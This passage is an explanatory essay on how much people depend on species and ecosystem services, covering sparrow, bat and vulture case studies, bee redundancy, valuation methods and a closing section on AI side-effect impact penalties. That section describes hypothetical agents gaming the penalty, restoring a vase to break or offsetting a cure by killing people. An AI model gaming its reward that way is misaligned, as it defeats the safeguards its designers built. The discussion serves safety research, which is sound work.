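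Before the campaign, harvests in counties that suited sparrows had not been falling relative to harvests elsewhere. From 1958 to 1961, they fell more than harvests elsewhere. An increase of one standard deviation in suitability, roughly the typical difference between a county and the average, was associated with an extra loss of 5.3 per cent of the rice crop and 8.7 per cent of the wheat. Frank and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields during the famine to the killing of sparrows.

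The government had expected larger harvests without sparrows, and it made the shortage worse by increasing the grain quotas of the counties that had lost the most birds. Frank and colleagues estimate that mortality was 9.6 per cent higher in the counties that suited sparrows best, which implies nearly two million deaths.

The effects of the sparrow campaign are hard to separate from those of everything else that happened in 1958. The campaign was part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to transform the economy, which also reorganised farming and increased steel production. Any policy that did more damage in counties with many sparrows would bias the estimate. The results changed little when the researchers controlled for how well each county suited the crops, steel production, livestock, farm machinery and grain quotas. But they could not measure how zealously each county's officials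 carried out Mao's policies.

They also had no records of pest numbers, so they could not check directly that insects caused the losses. Their indirect evidence is that production of sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, rose more in the counties that had lost more sparrows. That fits the explanation, but the state did not take sweet potatoes for its quotas, so farmers who had to hand over more of their grain had another reason to plant them.

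### Finding harm in unrelated records

In these three cases a disease, a drug or a government campaign had already removed a species, so researchers did not have to choose one. But they still had to guess where the harm would appear. They found it in infant mortality records, death registers and local histories, which nobody had compiled to study bats, vultures or sparrows. Someone who checked only crop yields would have missed the deaths in India.

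Frank found the bat case partly by luck. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *The other bat man*, he came across a report on white-nose syndrome around 2015 while browsing a government website. He already knew that bats ate crop pests, and he spent the next several years combining data on pesticides, farming and health. Economics journals then told him the paper had too much ecology, and ecologists disliked its economic approach.

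Searching many sets of records for unexpected effects would find more dependencies, but also more false ones. If researchers tested 100 outcomes unrelated to bats at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, they would expect about five to show an effect by chance. The livestock comparison in India helps guard against such false findings because it tests a specific prediction about how the harm happened.

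Difference-in-differences also works only if some places lose the species while others keep it or lose much less of it. If white-nose syndrome had killed the bats in every county at once, Frank would have had no comparison group. He also could not have used the method before the disease arrived, so any earlier warning would have needed another source.

The results can also take a long time. Frank's bat study appeared 18 years after the disease reached New York, and the sparrow study appeared 67 years after the campaign began. In China, rice and wheat harvests had largely recovered by 1965, after the government stopped killing sparrows. India banned diclofenac for animals in 2006, but some farmers kept using it illegally. When Frank and Sudarshan published their results in 2024, only a few thousand of the affected vultures remained in the wild.

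## Why the measured importance of a species depends on scale

India's vultures had no good replacement, but most species do, so losing one of them changes little in any single place or season. However, a bee that is redundant on one farm may be essential on the next, or on the same farm in a colder spring. Whether researchers find that a species matters therefore depends partly on how many places, years and ecological functions they study.

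### How many bees does a crop need?

Very few wild bee species make most of the visits to crop flowers, according to *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument* (Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues, 2015), which combined 90 studies of bees on 1,394 crop fields across five continents. Wild bees added an average of 3,251 dollars per hectare to the value of the crops, about as much as managed honeybees did. The studies found 785 wild species on crop flowers, an eighth of the species known in those countries and American states. Only 2 per cent of the known species, or about 125, each made 5 per cent or more of the visits in at least one study. Together, these species made almost 80 per cent of all visits.

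In the four countries with official lists of threatened bees, an average of 44 per cent of bee species were threatened, but these species made up only 0.3 per cent of the bees on crops. The common pollinators also coped well with intensive farming, and measures such as planting wildflowers roughly tripled their numbers. Kleijn and his co-authors meant this as a warning to conservationists, since a farmer who cared only about pollination would have no reason to protect most bee species.

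Rachael Winfree, the second author of that study, later led one that supports the opposite conclusion. For *Species turnover promotes the importance of bee diversity for crop pollination* (2018), Winfree, Reilly and colleagues netted bees in 48 fields of watermelon, blueberry and cranberry in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and counted the pollen grains that each type of bee left on a flower. They worked out the smallest set of species that could deliver half the average amount of pollen to every field. A single field needed between five and six species, sixteen fields of one crop needed more than four times as many, and all 48 fields needed 55. Delivering three quarters of the average amount to all 48 fields required 79 species, most of those they had caught.

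The two results are compatible because one team added up visits across all the fields, while the other required every field to get enough visits. An example with invented numbers shows the difference.

| | Farm A | Farm B | Farm C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common bee | 90 | 90 | 5 | 185 |
| Rare bee | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The common bee makes 80 per cent of the visits. If a farm needs 40 visits for a full crop, losing the rare bee does no harm at farms A and B, but farm C loses most of its harvest.

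Ecologists call the first pattern dominance, meaning that a few species deliver most of the pollen, and the second turnover, meaning that different species deliver it in different places. To separate their effects, Winfree and colleagues recalculated the results as if all the species in a field delivered equal shares of its pollen. Over the whole area, turnover raised the number of species needed by, on average, 14 times as much as dominance lowered it. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 58, so dominance sometimes had the larger effect.

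The figure of 55 species depends partly on the rule used to calculate it. A poorly pollinated field needs nearly all its bees, including the rare ones, to reach the target. Netting along a single strip also misses some bees, so part of the apparent turnover is probably chance. On the other hand, in two of the three crops the number of species needed was still rising when the team had no more fields to add.

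Even 79 species is a small fraction of the world's bees. *The value of pollinator species diversity* (Kremen, 2018) cites an estimate that 12 per cent of the 20,000 known species help to pollinate crops. Kleijn and colleagues point out that many of the rest feed on other plants and would probably ignore a crop even if its present pollinators disappeared. We should therefore not assume that every rare bee could replace a common one in pollinating crops.

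### Counting more years and more functions

A species can also be important in one year and not in another. In the global bee data, the largest contribution a species made to a crop's value was on average 16 times its mean contribution. Rogers, Tarpy and Burrack (2014) found in *Bee Species Diversity Enhances Productivity and Stability in a Perennial Crop* that different groups of bees on blueberries responded differently to the weather, which seemed to keep pollination steady. A researcher who visited only on warm days might have dismissed the bees that pollinated the blueberries in cold weather.

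The broadest test of this idea, *High plant diversity is needed to maintain ecosystem services* (Isbell, Calcagno and colleagues, 2011), reanalysed 17 grassland experiments in which ecologists had sown plots with different mixtures of species, 147 in all. The ecologists had measured functions such as plant growth and nutrient uptake in several years or places, sometimes under conditions such as extra carbon dioxide or grazing. Each combination of function, year, place and conditions counted as one context, for a total of 557. In any one context, about 27 per cent of the species in an experiment improved the result, so a one-year trial that measured only plant growth would have shown no benefit from nearly three quarters of its species. Across all the contexts, 84 per cent of the species improved the result at least once.

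The team measured the overlap between two contexts by dividing twice the number of species that mattered in both by the sum of the numbers that mattered in each. If ten species matter in one year, ten in the next and six in both, the overlap is 12/20, or 0.6. An overlap of 1 would mean that exactly the same plant species mattered in both contexts. The overlap they found was lower, and it fell further when contexts differed in two or three ways at once. Andy Hector, a co-author, had described a similar pattern to Scientific American after an earlier study of up to seven services. He said the groups of species important to any two services shared only a fifth to a half of their members.

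The 84 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The team's statistical rule for picking out influential species wrongly selects a species with no effect about one time in six. About half of these false effects will look beneficial, so a species with no effect would appear beneficial in about 8 per cent of tests. Each experiment covered more than 30 contexts on average. If the tests were independent, more than nine in ten species with no effect would appear beneficial at least once across that many contexts. The 27 per cent is more convincing because it is about three times what chance would produce. A further test showed that the lists of species did not vary at random from one context to the next.

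The grass *Pascopyrum smithii* improved the result in only 2 per cent of its contexts, but in one experiment in 2004 it raised soil carbon more than any other plant. It is hard to judge a single species from results like these, because the effect on soil carbon could be a rare speciality or a fluke.

### Replaceable species and irreplaceable functions

An economic model by Giglio, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Biodiversity Loss*, explains why an ecosystem with many species can seem not to need most of them. The model sorts species by function, such as pollination or pest control. Species with the same function can largely replace each other, but one function cannot easily replace another. The output of a function with S species, whose populations are n₁, n₂ and so on, is

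E_g = (n₁^r + n₂^r + … + n_S^r)^(1/r), where r = (ε − 1)/ε

The elasticity of substitution, ε, is greater than 1, and a higher value means that the species replace each other more easily. If every species has the same population, n, the formula simplifies to

E_g = n × S^(1 + v), where v = 1/(ε − 1)

Here v is the benefit of variety. Two species of 50 bees each provide more pollination than a single species of 100, perhaps because the two species fly at different times of day.

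When a species disappears, the survivors have less competition and multiply. In the model, n is proportional to S^(α − 1), where α is 0 if the survivors fully make up the lost numbers and 1 if they don't grow at all. Substituting this into the formula gives

E_g ∝ S^(1 + v) × S^(α − 1) = S^φ, where φ = v + α

The gain from one more species is then proportional to φ × S^(φ − 1). If φ is less than 1, this gain shrinks as S rises, so output is concave in the number of species, climbing steeply at first and then flattening.

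φ need not be less than 1. If the survivors don't grow, α is 1 and φ is greater than 1, so the first losses do the most damage. Giglio and colleagues assume a value below 1 because in field studies each extra species usually adds less than the last. Their lowest value, 0.3, is consistent with an estimate by Liang and colleagues from 777,126 forest plots in 44 countries. Giglio and colleagues treat higher values as the short-run effect, before the survivors have had time to multiply. The estimate for trees may not hold for bees or spiders, so 0.3 is best treated as an illustration.

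The functions combine in a similar formula:

E = (a₁E₁^q + a₂E₂^q + … )^(1/q), where q = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights a₁, a₂ and so on give the importance of each function. The elasticity between functions, σ, is less than 1, which makes q negative and means that the total falls to zero if any function does. With two equally important functions and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes

E = 2E₁E₂/(E₁ + E₂)

With E₂ fixed, a small increase in E₁ raises the total by 2E₂²/(E₁ + E₂)² per unit. This rate falls as E₁ grows, so each extra unit of pollination adds less to the total than the one before. Each extra pollinator species also adds less to pollination. Together, these effects make the curve flatter at the top and steeper at the bottom.

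Suppose a district has 100 pollinator species and 100 pest-control species, and φ is 0.3 for both functions. The table shows what happens as the pollinators disappear, with each column as a percentage of its own starting level. In the last column, the district had lost 90 of its pest-control species before it lost any pollinators.

| Pollinator species left | Pollination | All services, pest control intact | All services, pest control down to 10 species |
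|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| 50 | 81 | 90 | 93 |
| 10 | 50 | 67 | 75 |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With pest control intact, losing the first ten of 100 pollinator species removes 1.6 per cent of all services, while losing the last species alone removes 40 per cent. A straight-line projection from the first ten would therefore underestimate the effect of losing all 100, putting it at 16 per cent.

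Pollinators look even less important in the last column because pest control is already the main shortage. If functions could not make up for each other at all, that district could lose 90 pollinator species with no effect on its services, but every further loss would reduce those services.

Some field results support the idea that ecological functions depend on each other. In an experiment by Sutter and Albrecht, cited by Giglio and his co-authors, insect pollination alone raised a crop's yield by 7 per cent and simulated pest control alone by 6 per cent, but the two together raised it by 23 per cent. Adding the separate effects would have missed almost half the benefit. In an experiment by Fridley, which they also cite, mixtures of plants were twice as productive as single species on fertile plots, but variety made little difference on poor ones. In the Brazilian bean fields, by contrast,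 native pollinators seemed to matter less where farmers applied more nitrogen. An input can evidently replace a service in one crop and make it more valuable in another.

The model is too severe in letting its total fall to zero without pollination, since wheat and rice would still grow. It also gives equal weight to every species that performs a function, although a few common bee species do most crop pollination. Intensive farming tends to remove the rare species first, so early losses would probably reduce the total less than the table suggests, and later losses more. The economists tested the model using the cost of insuring government debt, which rises more after bad news about biodiversity in countries with depleted ecosystems. This test measures investors' fears rather than how ecosystems behave.

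### Do more species raise yields on working farms?

Studies of different farms get different answers, as we would expect if the value of a species depends this much on what else is present. *A global synthesis reveals biodiversity-mediated benefits for crop production* (Dainese, Martin and colleagues, 2019) combined 89 studies covering 1,475 locations. Fields with more species of pollinators and natural enemies of pests had better pollination and pest control, even after accounting for the number of animals and the dominance of common species. Where cropland had replaced other habitats, the loss of species explained up to half of the damage to these services, and yields also suffered.

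The results for pest control were much less clear in a larger database of 132 studies and 6,759 sites. Karp, Chaplin-Kramer and colleagues (2018), in *Crop pests and predators exhibit inconsistent responses to surrounding landscape composition*, asked whether farms with more natural habitat around them had fewer pests. They found no consistent trend. Pests, natural enemies, crop damage and yields sometimes rose with more habitat and sometimes fell.

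*Land-use impacts on crop yield* (Bucher, Batáry and colleagues, 2025) traces the links from farming methods to insects, to pollination and pest control, and to yields in 37 European datasets. In oilseed rape, fields with more bees had better pollination, which went with higher yields. In wheat and barley, more intensive farming went with higher yields, but pest control did not explain yield. Fields with more ground beetle species had better pest control but lower yields.

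The results differ partly because the teams measured different things. Dainese and colleagues counted the species in the field, while Karp and colleagues measured the habitat around it. More habitat does not always bring more natural enemies. *Archetype models upscale understanding of natural pest control response to land‐use change* describes European evidence that predators with a broad diet, which walk or fly between habitats, become more common where there is more uncropped land, while specialists that drift on the wind tend to decline or stay the same. The average effect across both groups could easily be close to zero.

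The same predators can help crops in one landscape and harm them in another. *Effectiveness of augmentative biological control depends on landscape context* reports an experiment in which researchers released predators onto crops. Where cropland covered less than 20 per cent of the surroundings, the releases reduced the number of caterpillars and the crop grew larger. Where it covered more than 40 per cent, the releases tended to have the opposite effect.

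Insecticide can also hide what predators do. Dainese's team linked pest control to yield using only fields without insecticide. *Effects of landscape simplicity on crop yield* (Madin and Nelson, 2023) reanalysed the data with simpler statistics and included the sprayed fields. The link between pollination and yield remained, but the one between pest control and yield was indistinguishable from chance until the analysis allowed for weather, soil and management. Farmers in simplified landscapes often have more pests and spray more, according to *More pests but less pesticide applications*, so spraying may mask a loss of natural enemies.

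The reanalysis also suggests that the average effects are small. An increase of one standard deviation in cropland cover was associated with a decrease of 0.16 standard deviations in pollination, and an increase of one standard deviation in pollination was associated with an increase of 0.28 standard deviations in yield. Multiplying the two gives a yield loss through pollination of about 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of added cropland cover.

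A further problem with the European data is that researchers measured pest control and yield on different scales. They judged pest control by how many aphids or seeds disappeared from cards, or by bite marks on dummy caterpillars, but often weighed the harvest of a whole field. Pests are unevenly spread, so a few cards could easily miss the worst patches. In a study of cereal leaf beetles cited by Bucher and colleagues, three quarters of the plants lost only 1.6 per cent of their grain weight, while a tenth lost 18 per cent. Many studies also last a single season, so, like the rice trial in Bangladesh, they may miss the outbreaks in which natural enemies matter most.

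None of this explains why fields with more kinds of beetle yielded less. It may be partly because some ground beetles eat grain or other predators, but the data show only associations. *Mixed effects of ecological intensification on natural pest control providers* (Elek, Růžičková and colleagues, 2020), a study of 14 Hungarian wheat fields, has the same limitation. Wheat next to land that farmers had taken out of production had fewer aphids but yielded much less grain. The team tested one explanation at a time, so it could not rule out that farmers had chosen to retire land beside their poorer fields. It is also possible that natural enemies add little to the yield of heavily fertilised European cereals in an ordinary year.

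### Telling a spare species from an unneeded one

Removing one bee species may have little effect on a crop either because many other species also pollinate it or because the crop does not need insect pollination. Losing a single kind of bee would change little in a well-visited watermelon field or in a maize field, which is pollinated by wind. Bagging the flowers would distinguish the two cases because it keeps out every insect. A small effect from removing one species is therefore no evidence that a crop depends only weakly on insect pollinators as a group.

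Even when a crop is known to need pollinators, the number of spare species that remain depends on the area surveyed. *Pollinator declines* compares two studies of bees. One found that half the species in a Midwestern locality disappeared over a century. The other found a decline of only 15 per cent across the north-eastern United States, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Species that survive elsewhere in a region may recolonise a place that has lost them, so the local figure alone can exaggerate the danger.

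A regional species list can also be falsely reassuring. If each field has different bees, a region can keep many species even when every field has few. But *Pesticides and habitat loss additively reduce wild bees in crop fields* found that fields with a higher pesticide hazard tended to have a subset of the bees found in less hazardous fields, so they generally add no species to the regional total.

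Giglio and colleagues concede that ecologists may never know exactly how much redundancy an ecosystem has left, but their model ignores that uncertainty. The uncertainty matters most when many people each do a little damage. Suppose that 100 farmers, or 100 AI agents working for them, each wiped out one pollinator species in the district with intact pest control. The first 90 would each reduce the district's services by an average of less than 0.4 per cent of the starting level. The last would eliminate the remaining 40 per cent.

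## Putting a figure on dependence

A single price per pollinator species would have misled the farmers in that district, because losing the last species did far more damage than losing the first. Economists who value a service that nobody sells must first decide which change to price. They can estimate how much one more unit of the service adds to output, what it would cost to replace the service, or how much damage people would suffer without it.

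### Three values for one orchard

Suppose an apple grower has eight patches of woodland where wild bees nest. With perfect pollination, the orchard would earn 200,000 dollars a year. With no insects, it would earn 72,000. Each patch halves whatever part of that 128,000-dollar gap remains, so with n patches the orchard earns

200,000 − 128,000 × (1/2)^n

With all eight patches, it earns 199,500 dollars. A beekeeper offers to pollinate the orchard equally well for 6,000 dollars a year.

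| Method | What it measures here | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | Income lost by clearing one patch | 500 |
| Replacement cost | Price of hives that do the same job | 6,000 |
| Damage prevented | Income lost if all the wild bees vanish and there are no hives | 127,500 |

The grower should use the first figure to decide whether to clear one patch, and the second to decide whether to clear all eight while hives are for rent. The third is what she would lose if hives became unavailable, because of disease, for example. Confusing the figures leads to large errors. Dividing 127,500 dollars by eight gives nearly 16,000 per patch, 32 times what the eighth patch adds. Multiplying 500 dollars by eight gives 4,000, about a thirtieth of what the eight patches add in total.

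Hives also make it profitable to clear more woodland. Suppose a neighbour will rent each cleared patch for 2,000 dollars a year. Without hives, the grower gains by clearing the eighth and seventh patches, which add only 500 and 1,000 dollars to her income. She gains nothing by clearing the sixth, which adds as much as the rent. With hives, she can clear all eight, collect 16,000 dollars in rent and pay 6,000 for the hives. Her accounts look better, but 127,500 dollars of her income now depends on the beekeeper.

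A replacement cost is a fair measure only if the substitute works as well as the original. American farmers who lost their bats bought more insecticide and still earned less, so the insecticide bill was only part of their loss. Some estimates therefore combine methods. Power cites one that uses both crop losses and insecticide spending to value natural pest control in the United States at 13.6 billion dollars a year.

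Simpson, the economist who gave the example of the blueberry bee, thinks that substitutes are usually the better choice where land is expensive. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services*, he compares the price of Californian almond land, 25,000 dollars or more an acre, with the 450 dollars an acre that growers pay each year to rent bees, and concludes that growers would give up little land for wild bees. That conclusion also depends on how many trees the bees from one acre of habitat can pollinate. At 5 per cent interest, a 25,000-dollar acre costs 1,250 dollars a year, so an acre of habitat would pay for itself if its bees replaced the rented hives on about three acres of trees. One large company in his article pays only about 200 dollars an acre for hives, so there the bees would have to replace the hives on about six acres. Simpson points out that if the bees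 from one acre can pollinate a great many trees, the grower needs very little habitat.

### Five figures for pollination

Estimates of the world's dependence on pollinators can also differ widely. The shares of crops and of food that Klein and colleagues reported include many crops that would lose only part of their harvest without pollinators. Aizen, Garibaldi and colleagues allowed for this in *How much does agriculture depend on pollinators?* (2009). They used production data for 87 crops from 1961 to 2006 and estimated that losing every pollinator would directly reduce total production by 3 to 8 per cent. Our World in Data's *How much of the world's food production is dependent on pollinators?* (2021) puts the loss at about 5 per cent in richer countries and 8 per cent in poorer ones.

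Replacing the lost food would take much more land than those percentages suggest. A crop that loses 65 per cent of its yield needs nearly three times its present area to produce the same harvest, and one that loses 95 per cent needs 20 times. Aizen and colleagues calculated that restoring the output of every crop would require a percentage increase in area several times the percentage fall in production. Farmers who cleared habitat for that land would presumably lose more wild pollinators.

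The best-known money value comes from Gallai, Salles and colleagues (2009), in *Economic valuation of the vulnerability of world agriculture confronted with pollinator decline*. For each crop and region, they calculated

value of pollination = price × quantity × dependence ratio

The total value of insect pollination in 2005 was 153 billion euros, or 9.5 per cent of the value of the world's food crops. The share is larger by value than by weight because crops that need insects tend to be expensive. The crop categories that depend on pollinators averaged 761 euros a tonne, while cereals, sugar crops and roots averaged 151.

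| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Leading food crops that benefit from pollinators | 76% of crops |
| Production of crops that benefit | 35% of weight |
| Production of crops that benefit | 39% of value |
| Production lost without pollinators | 3–8% of weight |
| Production lost without pollinators | 9.5% of value |

A world average also doesn't show which places would suffer most. West Africa grows 56 per cent of the world's stimulant crops, mainly cocoa and coffee, and about 90 per cent of the value of that harvest depends on insects. Without insects, world fruit production would go from 12 per cent above consumption, as it was in 2005, to 12 per cent below it.

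The figure of 153 billion euros uses current prices, but scarce fruit would cost more. Gallai and colleagues therefore also estimated the loss of consumer surplus, which is the difference between what people would be willing to pay and what they do pay. If a 1 per cent rise in price reduces demand by 1 per cent, the loss on each crop is

price × quantity × ln(1/(1 − D))

where D is the dependence ratio. For a crop with a ratio of 0.25, the loss is 29 per cent of the crop's present value. For one with a ratio of 0.95, it is three times the present value, because the price would rise twentyfold. The researchers concede that their assumption about demand probably fails for such a large rise. The world total is about 260 billion euros. It drops to about 190 billion if demand is more sensitive to price and rises to 310 billion if it is less so.

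*World relies on endangered bees for 153 billion euros*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, quotes one of the researchers describing that range, 190 to 310 billion euros, as the cost of replacing pollinators by other means, such as artificial pollination. In the paper, the range is the loss to consumers from higher prices. The two amounts would be equal only by coincidence, as the orchard shows.

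Farmers as a group might even earn more after losing pollinators. When demand for a crop responds weakly to price, a poor harvest raises the price by a larger percentage than it reduces sales. Gallai and colleagues give apples as an example, although they expect competition among growers to limit the gain. A government that judged the health of its orchards by growers' income could therefore mistake the loss of bees for an improvement.

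The paper says its total is not a forecast, because growers would switch crops or find other ways to pollinate their existing ones. The total also leaves out the seed that growers need for many vegetables and the insect-pollinated plants that feed cattle. The paper is less convincing on partial losses. It suggests scaling the results to any level of decline because yields rise in proportion to the number of pollinators. But where a crop already has enough bees, as American almonds do, losing a few would reduce yields much less than proportionally.

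*The importance of multi‐year studies and commercial yield metrics* reports a later estimate of 235 to 577 billion dollars a year in 2015 money, based on the same kind of dependence ratios but with 2009 prices and production. Prices, harvests and methods all affect the difference between this estimate and 153 billion euros, so we shouldn't take it as a sign that bees had become more useful.

### A price for the whole of nature

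The most famous estimate is much larger. In *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital* (1997), Robert Costanza and colleagues valued the services of all the world's ecosystems at about 33 trillion dollars a year, when the world's gross national product was about 18 trillion. They used other researchers' estimates for particular places to calculate an average value per hectare for each type of ecosystem, then multiplied it by that type's worldwide area.

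Some of the inputs to the estimate by Costanza's team were very rough. Gallai and colleagues traced the figure for crop pollination to a range of American values. The lower limit was $140 million, the value of American honey and beeswax in 1980, and the upper limit was $18.9 billion, the value of all American farm products that supposedly needed pollinators. Costanza's team chose $2 billion without further explanation and multiplied it by ten to cover the world. The result is about an eighth of Gallai's total for 2005, after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates.

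Better inputs would not have fixed the method, because the value of a hectare depends on how many others there are, as with the patches around the orchard. Simpson's example in Issues in Science and Technology is a strip of trees that filters polluted water before it reaches a stream. If the first 40 feet remove three quarters of the pollution, and each further 40 feet remove three quarters of what is left, less than a thousandth remains after 200 feet. Pricing every 40 feet like the first would greatly exaggerate the value of the whole strip.

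Economists also object that the total has no meaning. An economic value is what people would pay to keep something or accept for giving it up. People can't pay 33 trillion dollars a year out of an income of 18 trillion, and no payment could compensate them for losing every ecosystem, because they would not survive the loss. The economist Michael Toman called the estimate "a serious underestimate of infinity". The objection holds for the world's ecosystems as a whole, but not for every large total. We can describe a world without insect pollinators, in which people eat more wheat and less fruit, and meaningfully estimate how much worse off they would be, even if the estimate is inaccurate.

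Valuing a specific change avoids the problem. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues cite an analysis of Thai mangroves by Barbier and colleagues, who compared the income from shrimp ponds with the value of the fish habitat, wood and flood protection that the ponds destroyed. Converting a small part of the mangroves to ponds raised the combined value, but converting more reduced it. A planner can use that result to judge roughly how much to convert, which would not be possible from a price for all the world's mangroves.

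### Accounts, ratings and a review of both

Governments and banks now keep ongoing records of dependence. In the United Nations' ecosystem accounts, which its Statistical Commission adopted in 2021, statisticians record the area and condition of each ecosystem separately from the physical quantity of services it supplies. They can then value those services in money, and value the ecosystem itself by adding up the value of the services they expect it to supply in future, discounting later years. The commission made the physical accounts an international standard but gave the money accounts the weaker status of recognised principles and recommendations.

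The money accounts use exchange values, the prices services would sell for if there were a market. This lets statisticians compare them with gross domestic product, but it leaves out consumer surplus. Accounts for the orchard would probably value the bees at about the beekeeper's 6,000 dollars and omit the 127,500. The physical accounts are more useful as a warning, because they would show woodland shrinking while income from apples stayed flat. But they include only what somebody chooses to measure, so a soil fungus that no country counts will not appear in them.

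Banks more often use ENCORE, a free database run by the non-profit Global Canopy and two United Nations environmental bodies. It rates how much each type of economic activity relies on each of about two dozen ecosystem services, from very low to very high. The rating reflects how badly losing the service would disrupt production and how much money that would cost. A bank matches the ratings to the industries it lends to. In 2020, the Dutch central bank used ENCORE to estimate that 36 per cent of the investments it examined, or 510 billion euros, were in companies with a high or very high dependence on at least one service.

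ENCORE rates activities rather than individual farms, so an orchard with eight patches of woodland gets the same score as one with none. Like a dependence ratio, the score shows what a business needs but not whether the business is about to run short of it. The score can also be misleading if the research behind it is, as the standard tables were for Indiana's tomatoes.

IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, published an assessment of how businesses measure their dependence on nature in February 2026. It does not score industries itself. Jones, Polasky and colleagues (2026), in *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment*, instead set out three tests for any method:

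- coverage, which is whether it includes the relevant places and services;
- accuracy, which is whether its results are correct;
- responsiveness, which is whether it can link a change in nature to something the business did.

Methods that start from whole industries or regions cover more than observations at a single site, but less precisely. Central banks in at least eight countries and the European Union have studied how much their financial institutions depend on nature. According to Jones and colleagues, these studies do not distinguish between investments in the same sector, consider whether ecosystems can still supply the services those investments depend on, or follow changes over time. A bank's score could therefore stay the same while the farms it lends to steadily lose their pollinators.

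The assessment also found that existing tools under-represent pollination, climate regulation and other services that regulate the environment, and that researchers know less about how businesses depend on nature than about how businesses affect it. It notes that many decisions don't need accurate figures, as long as the figures point in the right direction. That is reasonable when a company is choosing between two raw materials, but it doesn't help when the tool leaves out a service.

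### Why people became better off as nature declined

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment found 15 of 24 ecosystem services in decline, yet life expectancy, education and income had risen in every major region since the 1970s. If people depended so heavily on these services, we might expect their lives to have become worse by now. These gains are the best evidence against large estimates of dependence, because they were observed rather than predicted by a model.

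The puzzle remains even with better measurement. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues checked whether averages hid a decline among the people most exposed to it. They found that the number of people in extreme poverty had fallen and conditions in poor and rural countries were often improving at least as fast as elsewhere. Natural disasters affected more people than before but killed fewer.

Food explains part of the improvement. Crops, livestock and fish farming were among the few services that grew, and they matter more to hungry people than most of the others. Across countries, the team found no link between human development and forest cover, water pollution or other available proxies for the remaining services. This is only weak evidence that those services don't matter, because countries also differ in government, medicine and schooling. The harm from losing services was easier to see at smaller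 scales. For example, the loss of wetlands around New Orleans contributed to the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

Substitution has also worked on a large scale. About 40 per cent of the protein in people's diets depends on nitrogen fertiliser made with fossil fuels, according to an estimate the team cites. But this substitute runs down another natural stock, the fossil fuels themselves. Many other services have no such replacement. A review of mangroves, coral reefs and seagrass beds identified 19 services, and people had found substitutes for only five.

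Technology has not reduced people's overall use of nature. The carbon released for each dollar of world output fell by 1.3 per cent a year, but output grew by 3.2 per cent a year, so total emissions rose. Farming has also become steadily more dependent on pollinators since the late 1970s, according to *Global agricultural productivity is threatened by increasing pollinator dependence*, because farmers have planted more of the crops that need them.

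The remaining explanation is that the harm has yet to arrive. This is hard to test because the harm could always come later. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues give examples of long delays, such as Canada's Atlantic cod fishery, which collapsed in the early 1990s after centuries of fishing and had not recovered nearly 20 years after it closed. But they could not say how long such delays usually last or how common they are. A local collapse also does less harm when people can buy fish from elsewhere, which they could not do if many fisheries failed together.

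The record shows that the losses so far have been bearable on average, and anyone who claims that each lost hectare costs people dearly has to explain that. It is much weaker evidence about the next losses. In the orchard, clearing the first five of eight patches reduces income by less than 8 per cent, but clearing the last three reduces it by more than half. A grower who had cleared five could reasonably report that she was doing well without them.

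Whether the global figures show progress or decline also depends on how easily produced capital can replace natural capital. Since 1992, according to Jones and colleagues, buildings, machines and other produced capital have roughly doubled per person, while natural capital has fallen by nearly 40 per cent. Suppose output depends equally on the two, and both start at 1. If they replace each other fairly easily, so that output is the square root of their product, it rises by about 10 per cent, to √(2 × 0.6) = 1.10. If they replace each other less easily, as in the earlier formula for combining ecosystem functions, it falls by about 8 per cent, to 2 × 2 × 0.6/(2 + 0.6) = 0.92. The right formula probably differs between services, since American growers can rent honeybees but Indian towns could not rent a replacement for vultures.

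## How impact measures score an agent's effects

Economists estimate the value of one named service at a time, whereas AI researchers who study side effects have tried to avoid having to name each thing that needs protection. They subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when the agent changes the world, and hope this will protect the vase, the spiders and anything else the designers forgot to list.

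Most impact measures share one general form, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote as

total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the state of the world after the agent acts, and s′ is the baseline state the designers compare it to. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference, and the weight β sets how heavily it counts.

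A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent with a strict rule against irreversible acts could never make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the agent will break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it will still walk round a vase when knocking it over would save only a second or two.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. This works well if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant on a small grid, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. Once the customer has eaten the dish, nothing can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt first. Similarly, if an agent took over a farm where the previous farmer had left few predators, their recovery would count as a change, and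 the agent might spray to prevent it.

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the result with a world in which nobody had switched the agent on. Later researchers usually compare it with a world in which the agent does nothing at every step, which they call the inaction baseline. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

But the agent may now have a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Without the agent, the vase would break, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. It does best to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave another example of this "offsetting", in which an agent cures cancer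 and then kills as many people as the disease would have.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent an agent that has lifted a vase off a conveyor belt from putting it back to reduce its measured impact. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing for that step alone. It is penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt. After that, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

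A one-step comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by then it will break even if the agent does nothing. The usual remedy is for the agent to use its model to simulate two futures, one in which it acts now and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from now on. The impact measure then penalizes the difference between them.

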